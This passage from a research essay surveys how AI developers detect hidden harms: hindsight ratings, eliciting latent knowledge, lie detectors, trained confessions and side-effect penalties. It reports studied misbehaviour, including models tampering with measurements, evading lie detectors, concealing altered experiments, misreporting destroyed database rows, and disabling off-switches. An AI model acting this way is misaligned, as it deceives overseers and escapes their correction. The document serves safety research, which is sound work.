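Petersen objects that the theory doesn't determine which informed assessment counts. Suppose an assistant encourages a man to spend three years on a novel and hides the fact that no publisher will want it. At 45, he knows the truth and thinks he wasted those years. At 65, he knows the same facts but cares less about success, and he thinks those years were among the best of his life. Both assessments are informed and autonomous. If the latest assessment is always the one that counts, how well his life went in his early forties changes every time he changes his mind.

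For a developer, this means the reward can depend on when the rater is asked. Extending the simulation doesn't help, because Liang and colleagues' theorem assumes the rater's preferences stay fixed. Choosing the latest assessment also rewards a system for changing what people want, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories. A reasonable compromise is to ask soon after the important facts come out, before the person's values have had much time to change, though this is a practical choice and Sumner's theory gives no particular reason to prefer it. Petersen himself doesn't think the objection refutes the theory, only that Sumner needs to say more.

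Petersen describes another case that raises doubts about relying on hindsight alone. A stranger points a gun at you, counts to ten, then walks away. The gun was a toy. Your terror rested on a false belief, so Sumner's theory seems to imply that you can't say how bad those seconds were for you until you learn the truth and reassess them. Petersen finds this unconvincing, and he seems right. If an assistant wrongly tells a patient that she has cancer, and she learns a week later that she is healthy, her relief may lead her to forgive the mistake, but she still had a dreadful week. As with the colonoscopy patients, a later rating can't replace asking people how they feel at the time.

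### Which harms hindsight catches

The method works best on delayed harms, provided the simulation runs long enough and includes them. A simulated year with the coffee machine could show its owner both the failed seals and their cause. A real year would teach her less, because she would blame the manufacturer. But the simulator has to include the fact that the descaler damages seals. If the developer uses the assistant's own model as the simulator, it may be missing the same information that the assistant was missing when it recommended the descaler.

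With third-party harms, the developer must also ask the people affected. A driver who sees a simulation of the traffic she causes on a residential street might still rate the trip highly because she saved four minutes. The residents, or models playing them, would have to rate it too, and someone would have to decide how to weigh their ratings against hers. Waiting longer for the user's rating can't replace asking them. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice. That may have harmed the users' friends and relatives, but the users' ratings would not have shown it however long the trial lasted.

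A delayed rating still misses harms the rater never feels, unless the developer tells the rater about them. Liang and colleagues report a similar failure of their own method. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model and said it was the only suitable one. The customer bought it and got the racks, so nothing in the simulated future gave cause for complaint. Training with hindsight had taught the chatbot not to lie about the racks, but the chatbot could still hide the cheaper model. The researchers also tested a version that shows the rater all the relevant information, which would include the cheaper model's price.

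The walker with the misnamed flower is a clearer case, because a simulation could run to the end of her life without showing anything wrong. She would lower her rating only if someone told her the right name.

Manipulation is harder to catch, because a person whose values have changed may approve of the change with full knowledge of the consequences. Once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he can watch a simulation of himself losing his friends and conclude that they were never worth having. Many of the real users in Sharma and colleagues' study who acted on false beliefs also expressed no regret. Harman (2009) discusses this kind of inference from later approval in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. One reason to distrust it is that Bob might have been just as glad if the system had left him alone, in which case his approval gives no reason to prefer the future in which it converted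 him. Sumner would dismiss Bob's approval if it came from indoctrination, but a developer can't tell that from the rating. She could show the outcome to someone who took no part in the conversation, though that person may not share Bob's original values.

In the shopping experiments, the researchers had a complete list of every product's features, so they could check what the customer had really bought. The owner of the photo archive has only the log. A simulator could show her opening the wedding album in ten years, but determining whether the pictures are intact requires information about the files that doesn't come from the log. Otherwise, the simulator's result depends on a guess about what an empty log means, as her own judgment does.

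## Getting the system to report what the overseer cannot see

The assistant may already contain the information that the owner of the photo archive lacks. If it discards error messages only when a move fails, something in its internal activity must distinguish failures from successes. Facts that an AI system represents internally but the overseer cannot observe are called latent knowledge. If a developer could train the assistant to report this knowledge honestly, the owner could ask it whether her photos were intact.

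### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the difficulty with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and has many locks and traps operated by an AI system. A learned model predicts what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video looks best to them. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A sequence that replaces the diamond with a good fake looks as successful as one that stops a thief.

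More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, partly because a capable enough system might fool every camera. They also think something has already gone wrong if an overseer has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system.

They would rather use the information in the predictor's calculations. The predictor can't reliably predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has stolen it unless those calculations somehow reflect the tampering. So they add a reporter, a second output that uses the calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how it works.

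### Two reporters with the same score

People can't supply the right answers about plans they don't understand. The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope it stays honest in complicated ones.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. In simple cases people's conclusions are correct, so the two reporters agree. After tampering that nobody can detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

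Suppose a developer trains a reporter on 1,000 photo archives, and raters decide whether each is intact by looking at the thumbnails. In 40 archives the thumbnails look fine but the full-size photos are damaged. A direct translator matches the raters on 960 archives, while a human simulator matches them on all 1,000, so training favours the human simulator. If the developer finds and removes the 40 misleading archives, both reporters match the raters on all 960 that remain, so the data no longer favour either one.

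The direct translator may not be the easier one to learn, even though the predictor has already done the difficult inference. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour it and describe how each could fail. One is to prefer simple reporters, but a predictor might represent the world in extremely fine detail, and translating that detail into words like "diamond" could require a more complex reporter than imitating a person's reasoning does.

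Another approach is to look for suspicious patterns across many answers. Suppose that when the system takes a certain action, it tampers with the camera 49% of the time and protects the diamond 1% of the time, but people think both outcomes are equally unlikely. Whenever the diamond appears on camera, a person would consider the two explanations about equally likely. A human simulator would therefore report roughly a 25% chance of tampering overall and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, but almost no chance of both. A direct translator would report 49% and 1%, and its answers would not be linked in this way. The developer could penalise the link, but a dishonest reporter could adjust its answers to avoid the penalty and still hide the tampering.

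These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the system reasons, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. Their arguments don't show that human simulators are common. Language models learn from a lot of text that distinguishes what is true from what somebody believes, which may make honest reporting easier to learn than it is in the SmartVault.

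*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tries to make use of such knowledge. The researchers attach a description of the evaluator and its weaknesses to every training example, then tell the trained model that an ideal evaluator will judge it. In one experiment, a small language model checked simple sums for evaluators who differed in how much they rewarded agreement with wrong answers. It approved 47.9% of wrong sums when trained without the descriptions and 21.6% when trained with them. In the other, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles. The descriptions raised its even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the original model's 82.0%.

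The sums were an easy test because the ideal evaluator was not very different from some of those used in training. For half the range of training evaluators, rejecting a wrong sum already earned more than approving it. Even so, three of the nine training runs failed. The step from evaluators who miss some tampering to one who misses none is larger.

### From simple questions to a target

Christiano and colleagues ask only for what they call narrow elicitation. The system has to answer questions that people already understand, in cases where the answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. It doesn't have to teach people new concepts.

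Suppose a camera shows a family that looks contented. The usual explanation is that they are, but the camera may be pointed at a video, the figures may be machines, or somebody may have trained the people to look happy. Narrow elicitation must distinguish the usual explanation from all of these, even if the system can't explain how the deception works.

An appendix to the report suggests how answers to such simple questions could define a goal for a very powerful system. Nobody today can judge what a plan will do to the world in a century, but a person can compare possible versions of herself tomorrow, given honest answers about whether each has eaten and is safe, and choose the one she would most trust to make the next decision. The system predicts whom that version would choose, and repeats this many times. It then takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best. Nobody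 in the chain has to take in a whole world at once, as a fully informed rater would.

The people who judge a future in this scheme don't live in it, so making its inhabitants easy to please doesn't improve its score. Subtler influence is harder to exclude. Suppose a woman watches a ten-second advertisement and five years later decides to devote her life to making paperclips, though no step along the way looked wrong to her. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing her with versions of herself who saw other advertisements she would have found equally acceptable. If almost none of them care about paperclips, the system shouldn't treat her new goal as what she really wants. The same comparison might count against Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories, even though he approves of it afterwards.

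But the majority can be wrong. If most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, the version of her who breathes ordinary air and stays sane would be in the minority. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to conditions like those people are adapted to. They also assume that a capable system can keep people safe and fairly happy while those people work out what they want, and they admit that small errors could build up along the chain. A developer who only wants to protect a photo archive can ignore the chain and ask whether the photos are intact.

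### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the problem of the two reporters into mathematics. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and define honesty by what the system itself believes:

honest answer = the most probable answer, given the system's own model of the world and what it observes

A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a system with enough information and ability is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding correct answers therefore looks like a good way to make a system honest.

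But the reward comes from an evaluator, who may be wrong. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, then every system that earns the highest possible reward tells the evaluator what the evaluator already believes. This happens with the 40 misleading archives. Unpredictable mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because the system may still earn the most reward by giving its own best guess.

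The impossibility theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes at all during training. Its proof compares two goals that the system might have learned:

U = 1 if the answer is the most likely truth, and 0 otherwise

V = 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's belief, and 0 otherwise

In training, the evaluator always believes the most likely truth, so the same answers earn full marks whether the goal is to report the most likely truth (U) or what the evaluator believes (V). Outside training, the evaluator is wrong about at least one question, and the best answer to it under U earns nothing under V. A system that always pursues V is therefore perfect in training but dishonest on that question. A training method that doesn't distinguish between systems that are perfect in training may produce this one, so it cannot guarantee an honest system.

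The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out certainty that a system is honest, but doesn't establish how likely a dishonest system is. It also depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. If a method might produce any system with a perfect training record, and one of those systems is dishonest, the conclusion follows almost immediately. Real training starts from a particular language model and changes it gradually, so it surely favours some systems over others. But nobody has proved that it favours the honest ones, so a developer still can't infer honesty from a perfect record.

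Some of the other assumptions make the problem easier than it is. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question clearly refers to one of those variables, and that the system is never mistaken about what it directly observes. Without these assumptions, even defining an honest answer would be harder.

The theorem leaves several routes open. Developers can make a hidden fact observable. For example, the checksums for the photo archive replace a guess about the files with a measurement. Developers can also look for training methods that favour honest systems among those that score equally well. Finally, the theorem covers only feedback on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out feedback based on a system's internal activity.

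### Measurement tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four sets of test cases for methods that look inside a model. Measurement tampering means making several measurements look good without achieving the result they are meant to track. In the simplest set, short programs describe a robber and a protector acting on a vault. Three checks test whether a diamond is in the vault, using its shine, its hardness and the vault's printed list of contents. A program can pass all three without the diamond by leaving a hard rock in the vault and rewriting the code behind the shine and contents checks.

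The other sets were more varied. One had stories about an AI system that must make a profit and might instead forge a bank's website. Another involved rules for rewriting texts, and the last had programs that could pass all their tests and still be wrong.

For each set, the researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements. They also had simple cases in which the measurements were always right. The task was to tell real successes from fake ones in the harder cases without using the correct answers. One method starts from cases where the measurements disagree. If only two of the three checks find a diamond, something odd has probably happened. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to recognise these cases, then applied it to cases where all the checks agreed.

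Four methods clearly beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. On the stories, the probe trained on disagreements did best but was far from perfect. On the faulty programs, no method made much progress. A method for eliciting latent knowledge can only find what the model knows, and the model was not very good at predicting the test results for those programs. It scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.97 for the vault checks.

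Roger and colleagues constructed their examples of tampering, while more recent work deals with cheating that models learn during training. *HACKTRACE* (2026) penalises a model when a detector judges that it cheated on a programming task. Late in a long training run, cheating made up 0.1% of passing solutions, compared with 1.6% when the penalty was based on the model's self-reports. Some models trained with the self-report penalty stopped giving solutions at all. The programming tasks are too different for a direct comparison with the 2023 results, but they are much closer to what developers face.

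### Training with lie detectors

Once a lie detector affects the reward, a model can get more reward by fooling it. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested when this happens in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using about 65,000 examples, each with a true and a false answer. In one example, a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The false answer is that everything has been normal.

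The researchers trained a detector on the internal activity of a language model, using the 5% of examples for which they assumed that careful raters had identified the lies. Simulated raters then judged the rest with the detector's help. A lie that the detector missed was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point, and a lie that it caught −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie chosen at random is worth on average

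−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

A random lie is worth more than the truth only if t, the share of lies the detector catches, is below 1/3. Yet when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models that learned by trying out their own answers lied more than 85% of the time. At t = 0.7 a random lie is worth −0.1, so these models must have learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector missed.

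Models were more likely to become honest when the detector caught over 90% of lies, or when training kept them close to an honest starting version. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers also lied less, under 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. A model that can't try new answers has little chance to discover what the detector misses. When training did little to keep a model close to its starting version, about 90% of its answers were lies that the detector missed. When this restraint was weakest, these answers all followed the same odd template.

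The exact thresholds probably won't carry over to other systems, because the study used simulated raters, one dataset, and models already trained to be honest. A developer who wants to catch more lies must accept more false alarms. Tightly limiting how far training moves a model from its starting point may also be impractical, because developers of advanced reasoning models tend to let their models move further.

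*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) reports both honesty and evasion in a more realistic setting, where models learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing the test answers into their code. Some of the evasive models changed their internal activity, which is a problem for any method that relies on reading it. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping additional monitors out of training, so that the developer can check whether the model has adapted to the detector used during training.

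### Trained confessions

A developer can also reward honesty separately from everything else. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model that gives its answer and then, on request, a confession listing what the answer was supposed to do, whether it did so, and any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. Admitting to cheating doesn't lower the reward for the answer, so the model can keep the reward from cheating and get more by admitting it.

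OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This figure depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as how often it confessed. It could mean that the model misbehaved in 44% of cases and failed to confess in a tenth of those, or that it misbehaved in 11% and failed to confess in 40% of those.

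The judge of the confessions can also be fooled, so it isn't obvious why the model should be honest in them. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing the tests by a trick, so it does better by using the trick. Suppose also that the judge would believe a false denial half the time. If the model confesses, it can point to the exact line of code that contains the trick. Confessing is the better choice if the judge accepts this evidence more than half the time.

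One experiment supports this. A model had to write sentences of a set length for a judge that was bad at counting, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words. The judge became worse at spotting these failures as training went on. The model's confessions became more accurate even though the same weak judge scored them, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

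The argument is weaker for harms that are hard to prove. Suppose an assistant has damaged an archive so subtly that the judge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing. If the assistant confesses, the judge has a 1 in 20 chance of misunderstanding the explanation and marking the confession as wrong. The assistant then does better by admitting to something trivial and leaving out the damage. In effect, it becomes a human simulator, reporting what the judge is likely to believe. The developer could offer a bonus for admitting serious harms, but the judge would still have to recognise them.

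Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training, and found that training made the model much more likely to admit bad behaviour. The exception was a test of whether the model deliberately did badly to avoid a limit on its use. Confessions seemed to get worse in that test, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers but not why it gave them. A monitor that read confessions was often less effective than one that read the model's written reasoning, though confessions helped in some tests. The fixed form of a confession may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about, which the written reasoning sometimes reveals.

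Other researchers have trained models to report on themselves. Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models on conversations in which a model answers a factual question, sometimes falsely, and then says whether it lied. When they questioned models that had hidden objectives, detection scored 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false accusations, against 0 without the training. Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that the method also led models to make more factual mistakes on similar questions, perhaps because the training conversations contain deliberate errors. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to raise an alarm when they secretly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, this cut the share of successful attacks that went undetected from 56% to 6%.

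A confession reveals a harm without removing the reward for causing it. The developer could subtract points for whatever the model admits, but then confessing would again lower the model's reward. This can backfire, as when models stopped giving solutions under HACKTRACE's self-report penalty. It is probably better to treat confessions as reports of faults in the training tasks. If the assistant admits that it discarded error messages to get a better rating, the developer can make the log impossible to suppress without changing the reward for the confession.

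### Questions for each theory of welfare

An honest system may still reveal a harm only when someone asks about it. Anthropic describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment, let it appear to succeed, and disclosed this only when asked directly. The questions a developer needs to ask depend on the theory of welfare behind the reward.

| Theory | What the developer needs to know | Question about the photo archive |
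|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Will anyone suffer? | Will anyone open a damaged photo and be upset? |
| Desire satisfaction | Is the world as the person wants it? | Are all the photos intact? |
| Objective list | Has anyone lost a listed good? | Does the owner have a false belief about her photos? |

The desire theorist's question suits narrow elicitation best, because it is about a plain fact and the owner can say in advance that she cares about it. The exception is Heathwood's version of the theory, in which what matters is whether she believes her photos are intact, and a human simulator will answer that correctly.

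The hedonist's question, whether anyone will suffer, requires a prediction that the assistant may be unable to make even if it knows exactly which files it damaged. A hedonist developer should therefore ask about the damage too, and estimate the suffering separately. The assistant might also expect nobody to suffer because it has hidden the damage well. Its answer would then be honest, but a developer who asked nothing else would never hear about the damage. The developer can ask about it in private, without upsetting the owner.

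Some questions about listed goods are as plain as the one about the photos, such as whether the assistant read messages it had no reason to open. But it is often unclear whether a friendship is genuine, or whether advice has weakened someone's autonomy, even when nothing unusual has happened. Christiano and colleagues think borderline cases matter little, because if it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. That is plausible for survival, but less so for friendship or autonomy. A developer who includes these goods will have to break them down into simpler questions, and may lose part of what made them valuable.

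These questions wouldn't help the walker if the assistant itself was wrong about her flower's name, because it would honestly repeat the mistake. They also don't cover harms that the developer hasn't thought of. The developer could ask the assistant what else it changed, but after moving an archive it could truthfully list thousands of new timestamps, temporary files and altered folder settings, and she would still have to work out which mattered.

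## Penalising side effects that nobody reports

A developer who doesn't know what to ask can instead measure how much the assistant changed its environment. If she penalises the change itself, a harm can lower the reward even if nobody notices it or complains.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns its reward by moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way, and because the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible accident. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider penalising side effects in general, meaning any changes outside the task. They expect such changes to be bad on average, because people have already arranged most places to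 suit themselves.

### Two measures of change

Most proposals have the same form:

reward = task reward − β × d(s, b)

Here s is the current state, b is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β sets how much that difference matters. The simplest d counts the features that differ, but it can give pushing a crate across an open floor the same penalty as wedging it in a corner where nobody can get it out.

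Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count lost possibilities instead. R(s, x) is how easily the system can get from state s to state x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the system can get there at all and 0 if it can't. Relative reachability is then

d(s, b) = average over all states x of max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Suppose a room has two rows of three squares. The robot starts at the top left, the vase stands in the top middle, and the goal is at the top right. The robot can reach the goal in two moves by walking through the vase, or in four by going round it. There are 11 possible states, five with the vase intact and the robot in one of the other squares, and six with the vase broken and the robot in any square. The robot can reach all 11 while the vase is intact, but only six once it is broken. Breaking the vase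 therefore scores 5/11, or about 0.45, and going round it scores 0. If each move reduces the reward by 0.1, the detour reduces it by 0.2 more than the direct route, and the robot goes round the vase when β is above 0.44.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) propose in *Conservative Agency*, uses a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. Let V be how well the system could do at one of these goals if it tried. The penalty for an action is

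Σ |V after acting − V after doing nothing| / Σ V after doing nothing

where the sums run over all the auxiliary goals. Suppose there are three such goals for the robot: keeping the vase whole, smashing it, and standing in the bottom left corner. Each is worth 1 if the robot can still achieve it. Walking through the vase makes the first goal impossible and leaves the other two achievable, so the penalty is 1/3. Turner and colleagues normally multiply the penalty by 0.67, which makes it 0.22 here, just enough to justify the detour.

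The designer doesn't have to know which goals matter. In the experiments, the auxiliary goals were random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in one of the test rooms. This seems to work because breaking things interferes with many goals at once, probably including the one the designer forgot to mention.

### Choosing the baseline

The obvious baseline is the system's starting state, but it also penalises the system for changes that other people make, which gives the system a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a sushi restaurant where a dish on a conveyor belt is about to reach a customer. Eating the dish can't be undone, so a robot that is only passing through takes it off the belt to avoid the penalty. With this baseline, the robot scored 0 for performance under both measures, on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A robot with no penalty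 scored 0.8.

The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the system had never done anything. A robot penalised for deviating from it leaves the customer's sushi alone, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But suppose the robot earns its reward by lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the robot the vase would have broken, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. To avoid the penalty, the robot collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. An assistant that rescues photos from a failing drive could likewise earn its reward and then delete them.

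To prevent this, Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, a comparison called the stepwise inaction baseline. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back. But putting a vase *on* a belt does no damage until later, so the designer also has to simulate each action's later effects.

The stepwise baseline also removes some desirable incentives to undo effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in a wind that will knock over a vase. The robot is penalised for the vase when it opens the door and gets no reward for closing it. They conclude that no existing baseline allows a system to undo its harmful side effects without also allowing it to undo its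 own good work.

Both inaction baselines rely on doing nothing being safe. If a system driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The system therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats while driving, since the crash would have spilled it too. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but admit that such defaults are hard to define for tasks in general.

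### Experiments in small games

Turner and colleagues tested the choices separately in five small grid worlds. The system could fail by wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| System | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Off-switch, vase |
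| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Vase |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, counting only losses | Off-switch |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, counting gains and losses | None |

A system that disables its off-switch can do more than one that is about to be shut down, so a measure that counts only losses of ability does not penalise this. Turner and colleagues therefore penalise gains in ability as well. The full version of their method also needed an accurate model of what would happen several steps later, and a version that learned without such a model disabled the switch.

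*SafeLife* is a harder game in which patterns of living cells grow and die on a large grid. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) scores task performance and side effects separately. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) measured damage to green cells, which the task reward ignored. Their method used a single auxiliary goal, which a small network derived from random exploration without information about which cells mattered.

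| Task | Damage, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |

A system penalised for every changed cell did less damage than one trained with attainable utility preservation in the second and third tasks, but it earned less reward. The first three tasks were static, so the system caused almost every change, and a crude count of changed cells worked well. In the fourth task, cells changed by themselves, and the system usually earned no reward.

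These results are good evidence that a general penalty can work without a list of things to protect. But they come from games in which the computer held a complete record of the state. They also depended on the size of the penalty, and when Turner and colleagues raised it far enough, the system stopped moving.

### Checking what language-model agents change

Today's language-model agents act on files, databases and accounts, where nobody can list every reachable state. Researchers have mostly turned to the narrower method of inspecting particular records after the agent finishes.

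Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small language models ordinary tasks on nine kinds of database, in 9,468 trials. They compared each database before and after, and never used the agent's own account as evidence. With default settings, agents permanently destroyed protected rows in about 15% of trials on the popular databases MySQL and SQLite. On Cassandra, they destroyed rows in 14% of trials, but its automatic snapshots could restore every row. Relative reachability makes the same distinction, because the original state is still reachable if someone can undo the deletion.

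In more than half of the trials with permanent loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy, usually because the task told it to remove everything not on a list. Comparing states doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake or followed a careless instruction, but it does reveal changes that the agent's report leaves out. At least a fifth of the trials with damage ended without a usable report, usually because the agent ran out of turns. When agents did report, they overlooked or denied the change at least 4% of the time.

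To separate side effects from requested changes, someone has to specify what the user allowed. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) counts an outcome as unintended if, among other things, a careful agent could have done the job without it. For example, a job may require making a script executable, but it usually doesn't require letting every user of the machine rewrite it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the permitted changes for each of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In one task, an agent that should cancel a single meeting cancels the whole series. Eleven models made changes outside the list in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The second figure is somewhat misleading because it includes ambiguous requests where the agent should have asked a question and any action counted as a violation. Without those requests, it is 4.1%.

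Neither kind of check necessarily finds harm to other people. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 tasks in which an agent can discover a danger to someone outside the conversation only by combining facts from different screens. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Server logs show whether the agent confirmed the booking. Openly available and other widely used models took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned first. Versions of Claude and GPT did so in at most 3.6% of runs, though most of them also left much of the harmless work undone.

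In 81% to 87% of its harmful runs, one DeepSeek model noted the conflict in its reasoning, confirmed the booking anyway and reported success without mentioning the danger. The colleague would have had no reason to give it a bad rating.

An impact penalty would have done little to help Mei. Zhou and colleagues also made a safe version of each task, and in Mei's the pool is at 32 °C. The agent changes the booking system in the same way in both versions, so a penalty based on that system's records would penalise the harmful and safe bookings equally. Lindner and colleagues make a similar point with a chemical plant that loses points for each kilogram of waste and may switch to a process that produces less waste, most of it toxic. Designers have to combine a measure of how much changed with a judgement of whether the change is bad.

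Other tools make changes easier to undo. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that shows the agent what each command did and holds the changes for the user to review. In one test, a command that should only have checked code for errors deleted two files, and the agent noticed and restored them. In another, the agent treated the deletion of a source folder as a normal part of publishing a program, but the user could still restore the folder. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a guard called POLAR that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Both tools apply the idea behind relative reachability, but neither computes it.

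### A vase, a photo archive and a diary

A broken vase is the easiest harm for these measures to detect. Nobody can restore it, so both relative reachability and any auxiliary goal that needs a whole vase will register the loss, whether the vase belongs to the user or to a neighbour who is away for the month.

Corrupting a photo also incurs a penalty, as long as there is no other copy. Under relative reachability, however, the penalty can barely grow after the first few photos. Suppose that each photo in an archive is either intact or damaged, and that the assistant can damage photos but not repair them. Each damaged photo halves the number of states the assistant can still reach. The penalty is 0.5 for one damaged photo, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten, so an assistant that has ruined ten photos can ruin 390 more with almost no further penalty. Attainable utility with one goal for each photo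 doesn't have this problem, because every damaged photo adds the same penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could give some states more weight than others, which might also help.

A penalty for the damage makes the assistant more careful about starting a risky move, but it doesn't make the assistant admit a failure. The photos are equally damaged whether the assistant logs the error or discards it, so both policies lose the same number of points. If the owner's ratings favoured silence before the penalty, as they did by 1.7 to 1 in the earlier example, they still favour it by the same margin.

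Suppose an assistant tidying a woman's laptop secretly copies her diary, and nobody ever reads the copy. The diary is unchanged. If the assistant can delete the copy, it can still reach every state it could reach before, so the relative reachability penalty for the copying is zero.

Attainable utility may record a slightly larger effect if one of the auxiliary goals is publishing the diary. Copying the diary leaves the assistant one step from publishing it instead of two. The discount that Turner and colleagues used in 2019 multiplies a goal's value by 0.996 for each step of delay, so the copy changes the value by only 0.004. But if the assistant's access to the laptop ends that evening, the copy preserves an ability that the assistant would otherwise have lost. A measure that counts gains and has a long enough horizon would then impose a penalty of nearly the goal's full value. Relative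 reachability would still impose no penalty, because it counts only losses.

If the assistant sends the copy to a server it doesn't control, it can no longer return to a state in which the diary exists only on the laptop. Relative reachability could then penalise the copying as it would penalise breaking a vase. But the state description would have to include the other server, which the developer may have no access to.

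Whether the copying harmed her depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist would say it didn't, since nobody felt anything. A desire theorist would say it did if she wanted the diary to stay private, unless the theory also requires her to know or believe that it was no longer private. A list theorist would say it did if the list includes privacy, as Nussbaum's does. Developers who accept either of the last two views need a record of what the system reads as well as what it changes.

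Many checks of agents don't include this. *Task Success Is Not Enough* ignores reading altogether, and Kaya and colleagues planned to score the copying of protected rows but didn't implement it. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) does check an agent's actions for any that collect more personal data than the task needs. An assistant that opened the diary while tidying the laptop would fail this test even if it never told anyone what it had read. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) similarly records what agents type into forms, because the final state of an app isn't enough to judge how they handled someone's data.

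An agent can leak private information without copying a file. *AgentTell* (2026) reports that the link an agent chooses to click can reveal a private fact about the user to the website. The user sees a completed task, and often an assurance that the agent protected her privacy.

### The view of welfare in each measure

Neither measure is defined in terms of welfare, but using one as a penalty still amounts to a view about what people can lose. Relative reachability works like an objective list with only one good on it, keeping options open. In its basic form it gives every state equal weight, so losing the ability to see one's photos counts no more than losing the ability to have a scratch in a particular place on the table. It also counts the system's options rather than the person's. If an assistant changes the password to a woman's email account and keeps the new one, she loses access,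 but the assistant can still reach every state it could before.

Attainable utility is closer to a desire theory for a designer who doesn't know what people desire. It is meant to keep the world suitable for many possible goals, in the hope that these include the goals people have. The resemblance is weaker when the goals are random, since nobody has most of them. A designer could choose goals that people do have, such as keeping their photos and their secrets, but that would mean writing a list again, and the list could leave things out.

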